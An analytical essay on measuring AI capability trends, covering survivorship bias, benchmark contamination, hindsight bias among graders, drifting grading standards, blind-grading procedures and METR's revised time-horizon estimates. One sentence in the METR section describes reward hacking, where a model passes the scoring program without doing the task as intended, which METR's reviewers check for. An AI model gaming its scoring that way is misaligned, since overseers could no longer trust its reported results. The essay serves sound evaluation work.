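People share impressive successes and embarrassing failures but rarely write down ordinary results, so the record of an old model isn't a random sample. Suppose the model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts at a task, and users post half of the successes and a tenth of the failures. The record then contains 15 successes and 7 failures, a success rate of 68%. If a new model gets 50% in a systematic test, a real gain of 20 points looks like a fall of 18. When failures get most of the attention, the old model looks weaker than it was, and progress looks faster than it was.

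Academic papers have their own bias, because researchers often test older or cheaper models. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the best model available with the average of the models in newly published papers. The gap was about 8 index points in April 2023 and 22 in April 2026. Over those three years, a trend drawn through the models in papers would have risen about 15 points less than one drawn through the best models. That 15-point difference is nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

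The choice of which old models to keep running can bias a measured trend. Anthropic considered Opus 3 its most aligned model when it came out, meaning the one that behaved most as its developers intended, and kept it available partly because users and researchers liked its character. A safety trend that used Opus 3 to represent 2024 would probably overstate how safe that year's models were and understate later improvement.

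### Old questions in new training data

Contamination, the leak of test questions into training data, usually makes progress look faster than it was because it mostly helps later models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and found contamination in 13.8% of them. It estimated that contamination raised models' scores by 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the subject. If only the newer of two models had this advantage, an apparent gain of 20 points would shrink to about 15 to 17.

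*Contamination Inflates Scores* tested 47 released models on both the original questions and paraphrases, since a model that does much better on the original wording has probably memorised it. Contamination raised scores but rarely changed the ranking. This finding helps with choosing between current models, which have had similar chances to see the test. It doesn't help much with a trend that starts before the test came out, because only the later scores are inflated.

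Memorization is a worse problem on some coding tests. When OpenAI explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it reported that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later found that the best pass rate on that test's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Comparing results on public and private tasks would help show how much of such a rise comes from memory.

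Contamination can occasionally inflate an old model's score. *The Double Measurement Confound* mentions a scaffold that supplies worked examples overlapping with the test questions. Rerunning an old model in that scaffold would give it answers it didn't have at release and make later progress look smaller than it was.

### A record for every score

A forecaster can keep these problems visible by recording where each score came from and whether it was observed, inferred or missing. These are invented entries for three items on an old model's record:

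| | Observed | Inferred | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Fixes a one-line bug | Completes a day's programming | Finds a security flaw |
| Score | Pass | Fail | Unknown |
| Source | Developer's launch report | Failure at an hour's programming in the same report | None in reports, papers or the press |
| Date | Tested March 2023 | Tested March 2023 | Searched December 2026 |
| Model version | March 2023 release | March 2023 release | March 2023 release |
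| Scaffold | One prompt, no tools | One prompt, no tools | None to record |

The version should identify a particular release, not just a product. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for new evaluations, which would remove much of this guesswork for anyone rescoring them later. For old systems, recording missing results separately from failures lets a forecaster recalculate the bounds when new evidence turns up. If Anthropic does make its past models available again, testers could run them to fill some of the gaps.

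## Grading old evidence without hindsight

Even with a complete record, anyone who grades GPT-2's outputs in 2026 knows what came after GPT-2, and that knowledge can distort the grade. Psychologists have mostly studied a closely related problem, hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more foreseeable than it was. A forecaster can avoid rubric drift by having one present-day panel grade every system, but everyone on that panel will know what came later.

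### What knowing the outcome does to a judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on hindsight. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), he gave Israeli students short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the description and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same text plus a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups.

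Fischhoff ran this experiment six times with different events and students, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely than students who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one run, students who read no outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, and those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2%.

The students also rated how much each fact in the description mattered, on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses got an average rating of 5.78 from students who read that the British won, 4.28 from those who read no outcome, and 4.11 from those who read that the Gurkhas won. This is probably the more worrying result for a grader, who has to decide which parts of an old system's record deserve attention.

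Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as if they didn't know it, and the average shift was still 9.2 points. Another 94 tried to guess the answers of students who hadn't been told the outcome, and the shift was 8.7 points.

Later work found a modest effect on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are close, because a correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations when the two groups are the same size.

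Results from replications of Fischhoff's second experiment have varied more. A 2021 replication with 890 participants found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a FORRT page that tracks replications. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preregistered study also titled *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. A forecaster therefore can't use a standard correction from this literature for a panel of AI graders.

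### Whether graders can correct for it

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, recommend asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently. In one study they describe, doctors who gave a reason for each of several competing diagnoses showed less hindsight bias, though still some. Roese and Vohs suggest stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of a tenth may conclude that the actual outcome was inevitable.

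They call this remedy consistently effective. But Guilbault and colleagues looked at remedies in general, and studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not find less of it than other studies. Expertise doesn't reliably help either. The 1991 analysis linked it to less bias, but the 2004 analysis, which covered more effects, found no relationship.

Clear instructions may reduce hindsight bias a little more than Fischhoff's results suggest. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that people lowered their estimates when they were asked for a hindsight judgement first and then a foresight one. Some of the bias may therefore come from how people understand the question. Still, hiding the outcome from graders is safer than asking them to ignore it.

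### Precursor or toy

In most of these experiments, people judged how likely an event was, whereas a rescorer judges how good a piece of work is. A closer comparison is *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024), in which emergency doctors and general practitioners judged the quality of care in written cases. In three of the four cases, more doctors rated the care inadequate if they read that the patient had done badly. The exception was a headache case with a rare bad outcome, which the doctors recognised as rare whichever version they read.

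Knowing what came next could push an old AI system's grade up or down. Suppose a 2020 model gets 3 out of 10 three-digit sums right. A grader who thinks of later models' success in mathematics may see the start of a real ability and give partial credit, which makes later progress look slower. Another grader, who has just been reading those models' proofs, may find the sums trivial and give nothing, which makes later progress look faster. The second error is partly a contrast effect, in which something looks worse beside something better. This effect can occur even if the grader has no belief about what was foreseeable.

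A grader can use some later knowledge without introducing bias. If someone found a prompt in 2025 that got the 2020 model to solve 9 out of 10 sums, a grader scoring that model's latent ability should use the result, because it is evidence about the same model. A different model's success in 2025 is no reason to change the 2020 model's score.

### When the monitors become stricter

Political scientists have argued for over a decade about what happens when graders' standards change. Amnesty International and the US State Department publish annual reports on human rights around the world, which researchers turn into scores. On one scale, a country gets 0 for frequent torture, 1 for some and 2 for none. Average scores on such scales hardly changed over 35 years.

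Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that the monitors had become stricter, which hid a real improvement. They looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and counted more acts as abuse. The State Department's section on torture in Guatemala, for example, grew from 329 words in 1981 to 3,669 in 2001. The country scored 0 in 1981, 1 in 1991 and 0 in 2001. A reader can't tell from the scores alone whether torture became more common after 1991 or the monitors recorded more of it.

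Fariss estimated the countries' behaviour and the monitors' standards together, with a form of item response theory. For the torture scale, a simplified version is:

chance of a 0 = F(α − βθ)

Here θ is how well the country really respects these rights, β is how closely the scale tracks θ, and α is how strict the monitors are. F is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

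Suppose β is 1, θ is 0 and α is −1. The chance of a 0 is then F(−1), or 27%. If the country improves until θ is 1 and the standard stays the same, the chance drops to 12%. But if α also rises by 1, the chance is F(0 − 1), which is 27% again, so the country's expected score is unchanged even though the country has improved.

Earlier models kept α constant. Fariss let it change from year to year for eight scales based on the annual reports. Something else then has to stay fixed, because otherwise a rise in θ and a rise in α could explain the same scores. For this, Fariss used five datasets on events such as genocides, mass killings and political executions. Their compilers correct old entries when new evidence appears, whereas nobody rewrites old annual reports.

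In this model, respect for human rights declined until the late 1970s and then improved. The model fitted the data better than the constant-standard version, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. The standard for political imprisonment did not change, although the model allowed it to. Fariss found this encouraging, since documenting political imprisonment was Amnesty's original mission.

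David Cingranelli, who co-created one of the main sets of scores, and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the improvement came almost entirely from the data on mass killing. When they replaced the other indicators with random numbers, they got the same upward trend. Fariss replied that they had provided little evidence that standards were constant or that human rights had not improved.

The objection matters for AI because a fixed reference can correct only for changes in the thing it measures. Suppose people grade AI models' essays each year, and a forecaster uses automatically marked programming tests as the fixed reference. If the models improve at programming but not at writing, the essay marks will stay flat while the test scores rise. Using a statistical model like Fariss's, the forecaster could wrongly infer that the graders had become stricter and the writing had improved. A safer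 reference is a set of old essays that each new panel grades again.

### The argument over democratic decline

Changes in how experts grade countries may have created a false appearance of decline in democracy, just as stricter grading may have hidden an improvement in human rights. Many democracy indices depend on country experts' judgements, and in recent years they have shown countries becoming less democratic, which political scientists call backsliding. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, found little sign of a global decline in indicators that need less judgement. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, but could not rule out that leaders were undermining democracy in ways that only experts would notice.

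In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024) also used observable indicators and found no change or, at most, a modest decline. The dispute is about the global average. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) point out that everyone involved agrees democracy is declining in at least some countries.

Much of the argument concerns Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that collects ratings from thousands of experts. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024) found that scholars who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic about American democracy than other experts. This is somewhat reassuring about V-Dem's choice of experts, but the comparison couldn't detect a pessimistic mood shared by all experts.

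V-Dem researchers tested the idea more directly in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought global democracy had declined over the past decade. About half answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country, and the rest answered it afterwards. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), the first group rated their own countries 0.31 on average and the second 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant.

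The survey also asked experts to rate the trend in their country's restaurant quality. Those who had just thought about global democracy rated it at 0.63, significantly lower than the 0.71 given by the others. Marquardt and colleagues take the two results as evidence that experts can keep their judgements about democracy separate from a general mood.

That may be right, but the test was weak. A question takes a few seconds to read, and these experts had already been hearing about democratic decline for years. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so the effect could be larger than the one on restaurants. The experts' earlier ratings are more reassuring, because those ratings tracked perceptions of their own country more closely than perceptions of the world.

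### Giving different graders the same work

V-Dem checks in two ways whether experts use its scales differently. It asks some experts to rate more than one country, so that their ratings overlap with those of other experts. It also asks experts to rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries. Experts who read the same vignette have the same evidence, so one who consistently gives lower ratings than another is probably stricter. A statistical model uses the overlapping ratings to put experts' ratings on a common scale.

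A forecaster can measure how much two graders differ in strictness by having both score the same packet of AI outputs. If one grader gives the packet an average of 62 and the other gives it 56, the second is about 6 points stricter on that kind of work. The packet should include weak, middling and strong outputs, because the two graders may agree about good work and differ widely about bad work.

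Graders need to mark the same packet again each year to check whether they have all become stricter since the last round. Overlapping grades from a single year show only how graders differ from one another.

### A trend with both faults

In an invented example, four yearly systems improve by 10 points a year, and graders' standards tighten by 2 points a year:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Gain per year |
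|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality by 2023's standard | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Release-time scores | 40 | 48 | 56 | 64 | 8 |
| One 2026 panel | 34 | 44 | 54 | 64 | 10 |
| The same panel with hindsight | 31 | 42 | 53 | 64 | 11 |

The 2026 panel gives lower marks than the original graders, but it is equally strict with every system, so it recovers the true gain. In the last row, hindsight lowers each system's score by 1 point for every year of its age. The three-year-old system scores 3 points too low, and the panel reports a gain of 11 points a year. If the panel had instead treated old systems as precursors and marked them too high by the same amounts, it would have reported a gain of 9 points a year.

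Here the panel with hindsight is still closer to the truth than the release-time scores. If it marked the 2023 system 6 points too low, the two would be equally accurate, and with a larger error the panel would be worse. The effect of a fixed penalty also depends on the length of the trend. Marking the oldest system 3 points too low adds 3 points to the measured annual gain over one year, but only 0.3 over ten. If standards keep tightening by 2 points a year, the measured annual gain is 2 points too low however long the trend is.

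### Using an AI model as the grader

An AI grader can mark thousands of old outputs in a day, so a forecaster can regrade a whole archive whenever the rubric changes. But a present-day model's training data includes much of what people later wrote about earlier systems, and telling the model to grade as if it were 2023 doesn't remove that information. The same problem, usually called leakage, arises in backtests, where a model "predicts" events that happened before its training data ends.

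One way to avoid hindsight is to use an older model as the grader, if its training data ends before the graded systems' successors appeared. But that model may be too weak to grade the newest outputs, and measuring a trend requires the same grader for the oldest and newest outputs.

AI graders make it easier to measure the effect of a label. Fischhoff needed separate groups of students because people can't unlearn an outcome, but a forecaster can send a model the same output in separate requests, once with no date, once labelled 2023 and once labelled 2026. As long as the grader keeps no memory between requests, any consistent difference in the marks comes from the label. For example, if outputs average 54 with no date and 51 when labelled 2023, the label lowers their marks by 3 points. The test can't detect bias that arises when the grader recognises an output without a label.

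A new version of the grader can also apply a different standard. Suppose one version gives a 2025 system 60, and its replacement gives a 2026 system 66. If the replacement gives the 2025 outputs only 56, the gain on a single standard is 10 points instead of 6. The forecaster can discover this only by running both versions on some of the same outputs before the developer withdraws the old version. A grader with published weights avoids this deadline. With any other grader, the forecaster should record the exact version, prompt and settings, and keep every output with its mark.

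### A blind-grading procedure

Whether the graders are people or models, the forecaster should remove system names, dates and version numbers from the outputs, then shuffle old and new outputs together. If graders scored all the old outputs in the morning and all the new ones in the afternoon, the effect of tiredness on their scores could be mistaken for a trend.

When old and new outputs are mixed, a mediocre old answer may look worse straight after an excellent new one. To check for this, the forecaster can compare the marks of old outputs that followed another old output with the marks of those that followed a new one. If the gap is large, graders may need a break or a standard example between items.

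Some old outputs should be graded twice. Hidden repeats within a round measure how consistent a grader is, and repeats from the previous round are used to check whether standards have moved. Suppose last year's panel gave 50 outputs an average of 54, and this year's panel gives the same outputs 52. The best estimate is that standards have tightened by 2 points, but marks for individual outputs vary at random. If the changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the drift runs from about −0.8 to 4.8 points, so there may have been no drift. With 200 outputs, it runs from about 0.6 to 3.4. Detecting a 2-point drift therefore takes a couple of hundred repeats, and a forecaster with only 50 should say that the drift is too uncertain to correct for.

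The forecaster should publish the estimated drift with its interval, along with both the raw and the corrected scores. The individual marks for the repeats are also worth publishing, because the shift may be larger at the bottom of the scale than at the top, as with NAEP's 2004 revision.

### When the style gives the age away

Removing a model's name doesn't help if graders recognise its work. OpenAI introduced GPT-2 with a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which many AI researchers would recognise. Less famous outputs also contain signs of their age. Early models often drifted into repetition, and early versions of ChatGPT often reminded users that they were talking to a language model. In an agent's transcript, the format of the tool calls may reveal the scaffold and therefore the year.

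To test whether style reveals an output's age, graders can guess the year it was produced after marking it. With equal numbers of outputs from four years, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Graders will probably beat that even if the style reveals nothing, because worse answers usually come from older systems. It is therefore better to check the guesses only among outputs that received about the same mark. If graders can still tell 2023 outputs from 2026 outputs in that group, they are recognizing the age from the style.

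Failed blinding can also make hindsight look harmless. If graders recognise the old outputs even with the dates hidden, adding the correct dates won't change their marks much, and the forecaster may wrongly conclude that knowing the date has no effect.

Rewriting everything in one style hides some of the clues but can change the quality. If an editor's corrections raise old outputs by 5 points and new ones by 1, the measured gain shrinks by 4 points. For mathematics and programming, it is often better to grade only the final answer, or to run the program to see whether it works. That isn't possible for essays or advice, where style is part of what graders judge.

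Documents are the hardest to disguise because a developer's launch report describes the system and its rivals in detail. One person can extract the relevant facts, such as the tasks set and how many the system completed, and pass them without names to someone else who assigns the level. This mostly blinds the grader, but the person choosing the facts still knows which system they describe. Fischhoff's students disagreed about which facts mattered after reading different outcomes, so two people should select the facts separately and compare what they left out.

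## Running old models on a changed test: METR's time horizons

Hindsight is much less of a problem when a program marks the attempts. METR tests models mainly on software tasks, and a program uses the same rules for every model to decide whether an attempt passed. In January 2026 METR revised its tasks, ran some old models on the new set and published the scores from both sets. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although none of these models had changed. GPT-4's old scores were also retrospective, because METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, more than a year after both versions came out.

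### From human minutes to a time horizon

To measure time horizons, METR starts by timing people on the tasks. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to finish each task as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. The shortest tasks take people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Some tasks have no reliable timing, often because nobody succeeded, and METR then usually relies on an expert's estimate. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of such tasks at 29% in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

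The professionals have never seen the task or the code, so METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

A model then attempts each task about six times in a scaffold. METR's reviewers check suspicious passes for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended. METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

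chance of success = F(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and F is the logistic function, as in Fariss's model of human rights scores. When t equals h, the expression inside F is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

Suppose h is 2 hours and β is 1, using natural logarithms. The model has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an 8-hour one. If β is 0.5, success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is still 2 hours, but the 80% horizon is only 7.5 minutes.

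Because some tasks are near copies of one another, METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR fits each model's curve separately and doesn't use release dates, so the procedure doesn't force horizons to grow exponentially over time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in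 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would have agreed in about 60%. Repeated runs of a task therefore add less information than independent runs would, and precision depends mostly on having many different tasks.

### The January 2026 revision

METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the total from 170 to 228. It also changed 53 of the tasks it kept: 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time, and 13 got both. METR usually changed or removed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had an error, or there was an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them.

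At the same time, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built, to Inspect, an open-source alternative from the UK AI Security Institute.

It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had scored before. Developers had withdrawn some of the others. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the part of the scaffold that lets a model use tools. Some models had been so far behind the best ones at release that new scores were unlikely to affect the trend. These are some of the results, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

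| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Most of the new estimates are within the old intervals, so the revision looks minor for a single model. But the estimates went down for older models and up for newer ones, which makes the trend steeper. The revision also removed an apparent improvement between two versions of GPT-4. The November version's horizon was 57% longer than the March version's on the old tasks, but the two are practically equal on the new ones.

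### How much faster the trend became

The effect is easiest to see with two models. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 877 days later. The doubling time between them is the number of days divided by the number of doublings:

doubling time = days ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

| Scores used | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Doublings | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
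| Old tasks for both | 5.4 min | 138 min | 4.7 | 188 |
| New tasks for both | 3.5 min | 214 min | 5.9 | 148 |
| Old for GPT-4, new for GPT-5 | 5.4 min | 214 min | 5.3 | 165 |

This is an illustration, not METR's fit, which uses many more models. The third row is what a forecaster would get by adding new scores to an old chart without rerunning GPT-4. It includes GPT-5's gain from the new tasks but not GPT-4's loss, so it doesn't describe progress on either set of tasks.

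In METR's own fit, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, which is roughly the drop in the doubling time. The number of doublings per year rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

The old estimate of 165 days had an interval from 129 to 211, so the new estimate of 131 days lies just inside it. But METR points out that this interval covers the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks. Because 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old set, the two estimates should have been closer together. METR thinks that the added tasks differ slightly in their distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them, and that the new trend therefore measures something slightly different. The two fits also used different models.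 The old data included 17 models that had been the best available at release, while the new data included only 11.

The doubling time for the full period since 2019 was 196 days in both versions. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR reused the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Those models are at the early end of the trend line, where points have the most influence on its slope.

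New scores for these three models might not have changed the result much, though. If the time horizon doubles every 196 days, it doubles about 12 times between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-5. If rerunning GPT-2 had halved its horizon, there would be about 13 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 181 days. An error of that size would change the doubling time much more if the trend were measured over only the 877 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

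### Separating the tasks from the software

METR had changed both the tasks and the software, so either could have moved the scores. It could check which mattered more because some of the older models still ran. METR tested three of them with every combination of old and new. Their horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
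|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect, and lowered GPT-4o's by 35% and 17% respectively. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed. The intervals around all these figures are wide, but as in the revision as a whole, the weaker model's score fell and the stronger model's rose.

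The software had a less consistent effect. Moving to Inspect cut o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. METR compared two newer models on the old tasks only, and the move raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. Some of this is chance, but a task-by-task comparison found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because its scaffold and prompts suited them slightly better. METR concluded that most of the changes in its published horizons came from the tasks and random noise, and a fairly small share from the software.

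GPT-4's result supports this conclusion. METR ran the March 2023 version on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew the model, so the move to Inspect can't explain the 35% fall in its time horizon.

### A mistake in the curve

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in how it fitted its curves. The procedure had included regularization, a penalty meant to keep estimates from becoming extreme. The penalty grew with the square of β, so it made every curve a little too shallow.

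A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its 50% point lies near or beyond the longest ones. If its curve is too shallow, it falls to 50% at too long a task length, which overstates the horizon. The same error understates the horizon of a weak model, which fails most tasks. The penalty had therefore exaggerated the growth from old models to new ones. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

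A 20% error at one end of a trend has a fairly small effect on the doubling time. If GPT-5's time horizon in the two-model illustration were 171 minutes instead of 214, the doubling time would rise from 148 days to 156, a change of 8 days, whereas changing the tasks moved it by 40 days.

### When a better record lowers the score

After finding this mistake, METR checked how much its other choices mattered. It mostly used Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

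In one check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there make the whole curve shallower. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it dropped to 80% later and to 50% sooner.

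In January, METR (2026) had acknowledged a related problem at the other end of the curve. If a model gets better at tasks it passes only 20% of the time, its 80% horizon can fall. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. METR said a more flexible curve would be better, but it had wanted a method people could easily understand.

These are the effects on 50% horizons of some other reasonable choices:

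| Change in the analysis | Effect on recent models |
|---|---|
| A different success curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Private tasks only | Within 5–10% for most, down 40% for Opus 4.6 |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | Down 10–15% |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Down about 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

The 40% drop for Opus 4.6 comes almost entirely from the five tasks that METR uses from RE-Bench, a collection of AI research problems. All five are public. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every attempt. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks for contamination found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at this type of work. METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a handful of long tasks can matter.

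Errors in task lengths affect the top of the range most. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. When measurements are this noisy, the highest ones tend to be too high. Many of the "20-hour" tasks probably take less than 20 hours, so models that pass them get too much credit. METR found that these errors had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

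Most of these choices would lower the newest scores and barely change the old ones, so recent progress would look somewhat slower. The results generally stay within METR's published intervals, partly because those are so wide. METR considers its choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than anything in the analysis.

### The flat stretch where GPT-4 sits

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's human time makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested this by letting the data determine the relationship. Their simpler version is:

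chance of success = F(α − β × f(log t))

Here α is a model's ability, and f is a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can rise or stay level but never fall. Over most of the range, f turned out to be close to the straight line that METR's assumption implies, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

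Nguyen and Fithian's second version uses item response theory to give each task its own difficulty, which can be above or below what its human time predicts. They tested both versions on families of tasks left out of the fit. They compared them with a variant of METR's curve that has one slope for all models and that METR had found to predict better than the original. Both versions had lower prediction errors than this baseline on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mostly from GPT-4's era. For some of these, the new horizon fell outside METR's 95% interval. The evidence is stronger for the models as a group than for any single model.

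The fall from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 among the rescored GPT-4s represents almost no change in difficulty, because both values are in the flat stretch. The flat stretch also makes GPT-4 a poor starting point for a trend measured in minutes. On the new tasks, the doubling time from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be 130 days if GPT-4's horizon were 2 minutes, and 198 days if it were 10 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities from their second version without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the paper's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks even where its minutes are wrong. This should reassure someone who wants to know whether models are improving steadily, but it is less helpful for forecasting when AI will be able to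 do a month's work, because that forecast depends on the conversion into human time.

The paper doesn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but it warns that nobody knows the shape of f beyond about 30 hours, where METR had no tasks. Horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability if f is flat there too, or stall while models keep improving if it is steep.

### Errors that cancel out

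METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as a task's exact length. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in late November 2026, instead allowed for failed attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks that no one had completed.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, presumably because an average of successes leaves out people who would have needed longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

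Doubling times are more stable because they depend on the ratio between horizons. Multiplying GPT-4's 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's 214 by 2.3 gives about 8 and 492 minutes, but leaves GPT-5's horizon 61 times as long as GPT-4's and the doubling time at 148 days. A forecaster can therefore trust METR's growth rate more than the claim that a particular model has a horizon of, say, four hours.

An error that varies with task length doesn't cancel out. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and METR would be underestimating growth. For example, if GPT-5's horizon should be twice as long as METR estimated and GPT-4's is correct, the doubling time between them is about 126 days. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

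### Tasks that take a week

The revised tasks soon became too easy as well. In February METR (2026) noted that the tasks behind its original horizons had mostly taken people eight hours or less, and that it would have to build longer ones. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks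 that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

That is about 110 days. Comparing this figure with those for other periods doesn't test whether progress has accelerated, because the figures cover different periods and different tasks. Progress seems to have sped up a lot compared with the 196 days for the period since 2019 and slightly compared with the 131 days since 2023, but it seems to have slowed down compared with the 89 days since 2024.

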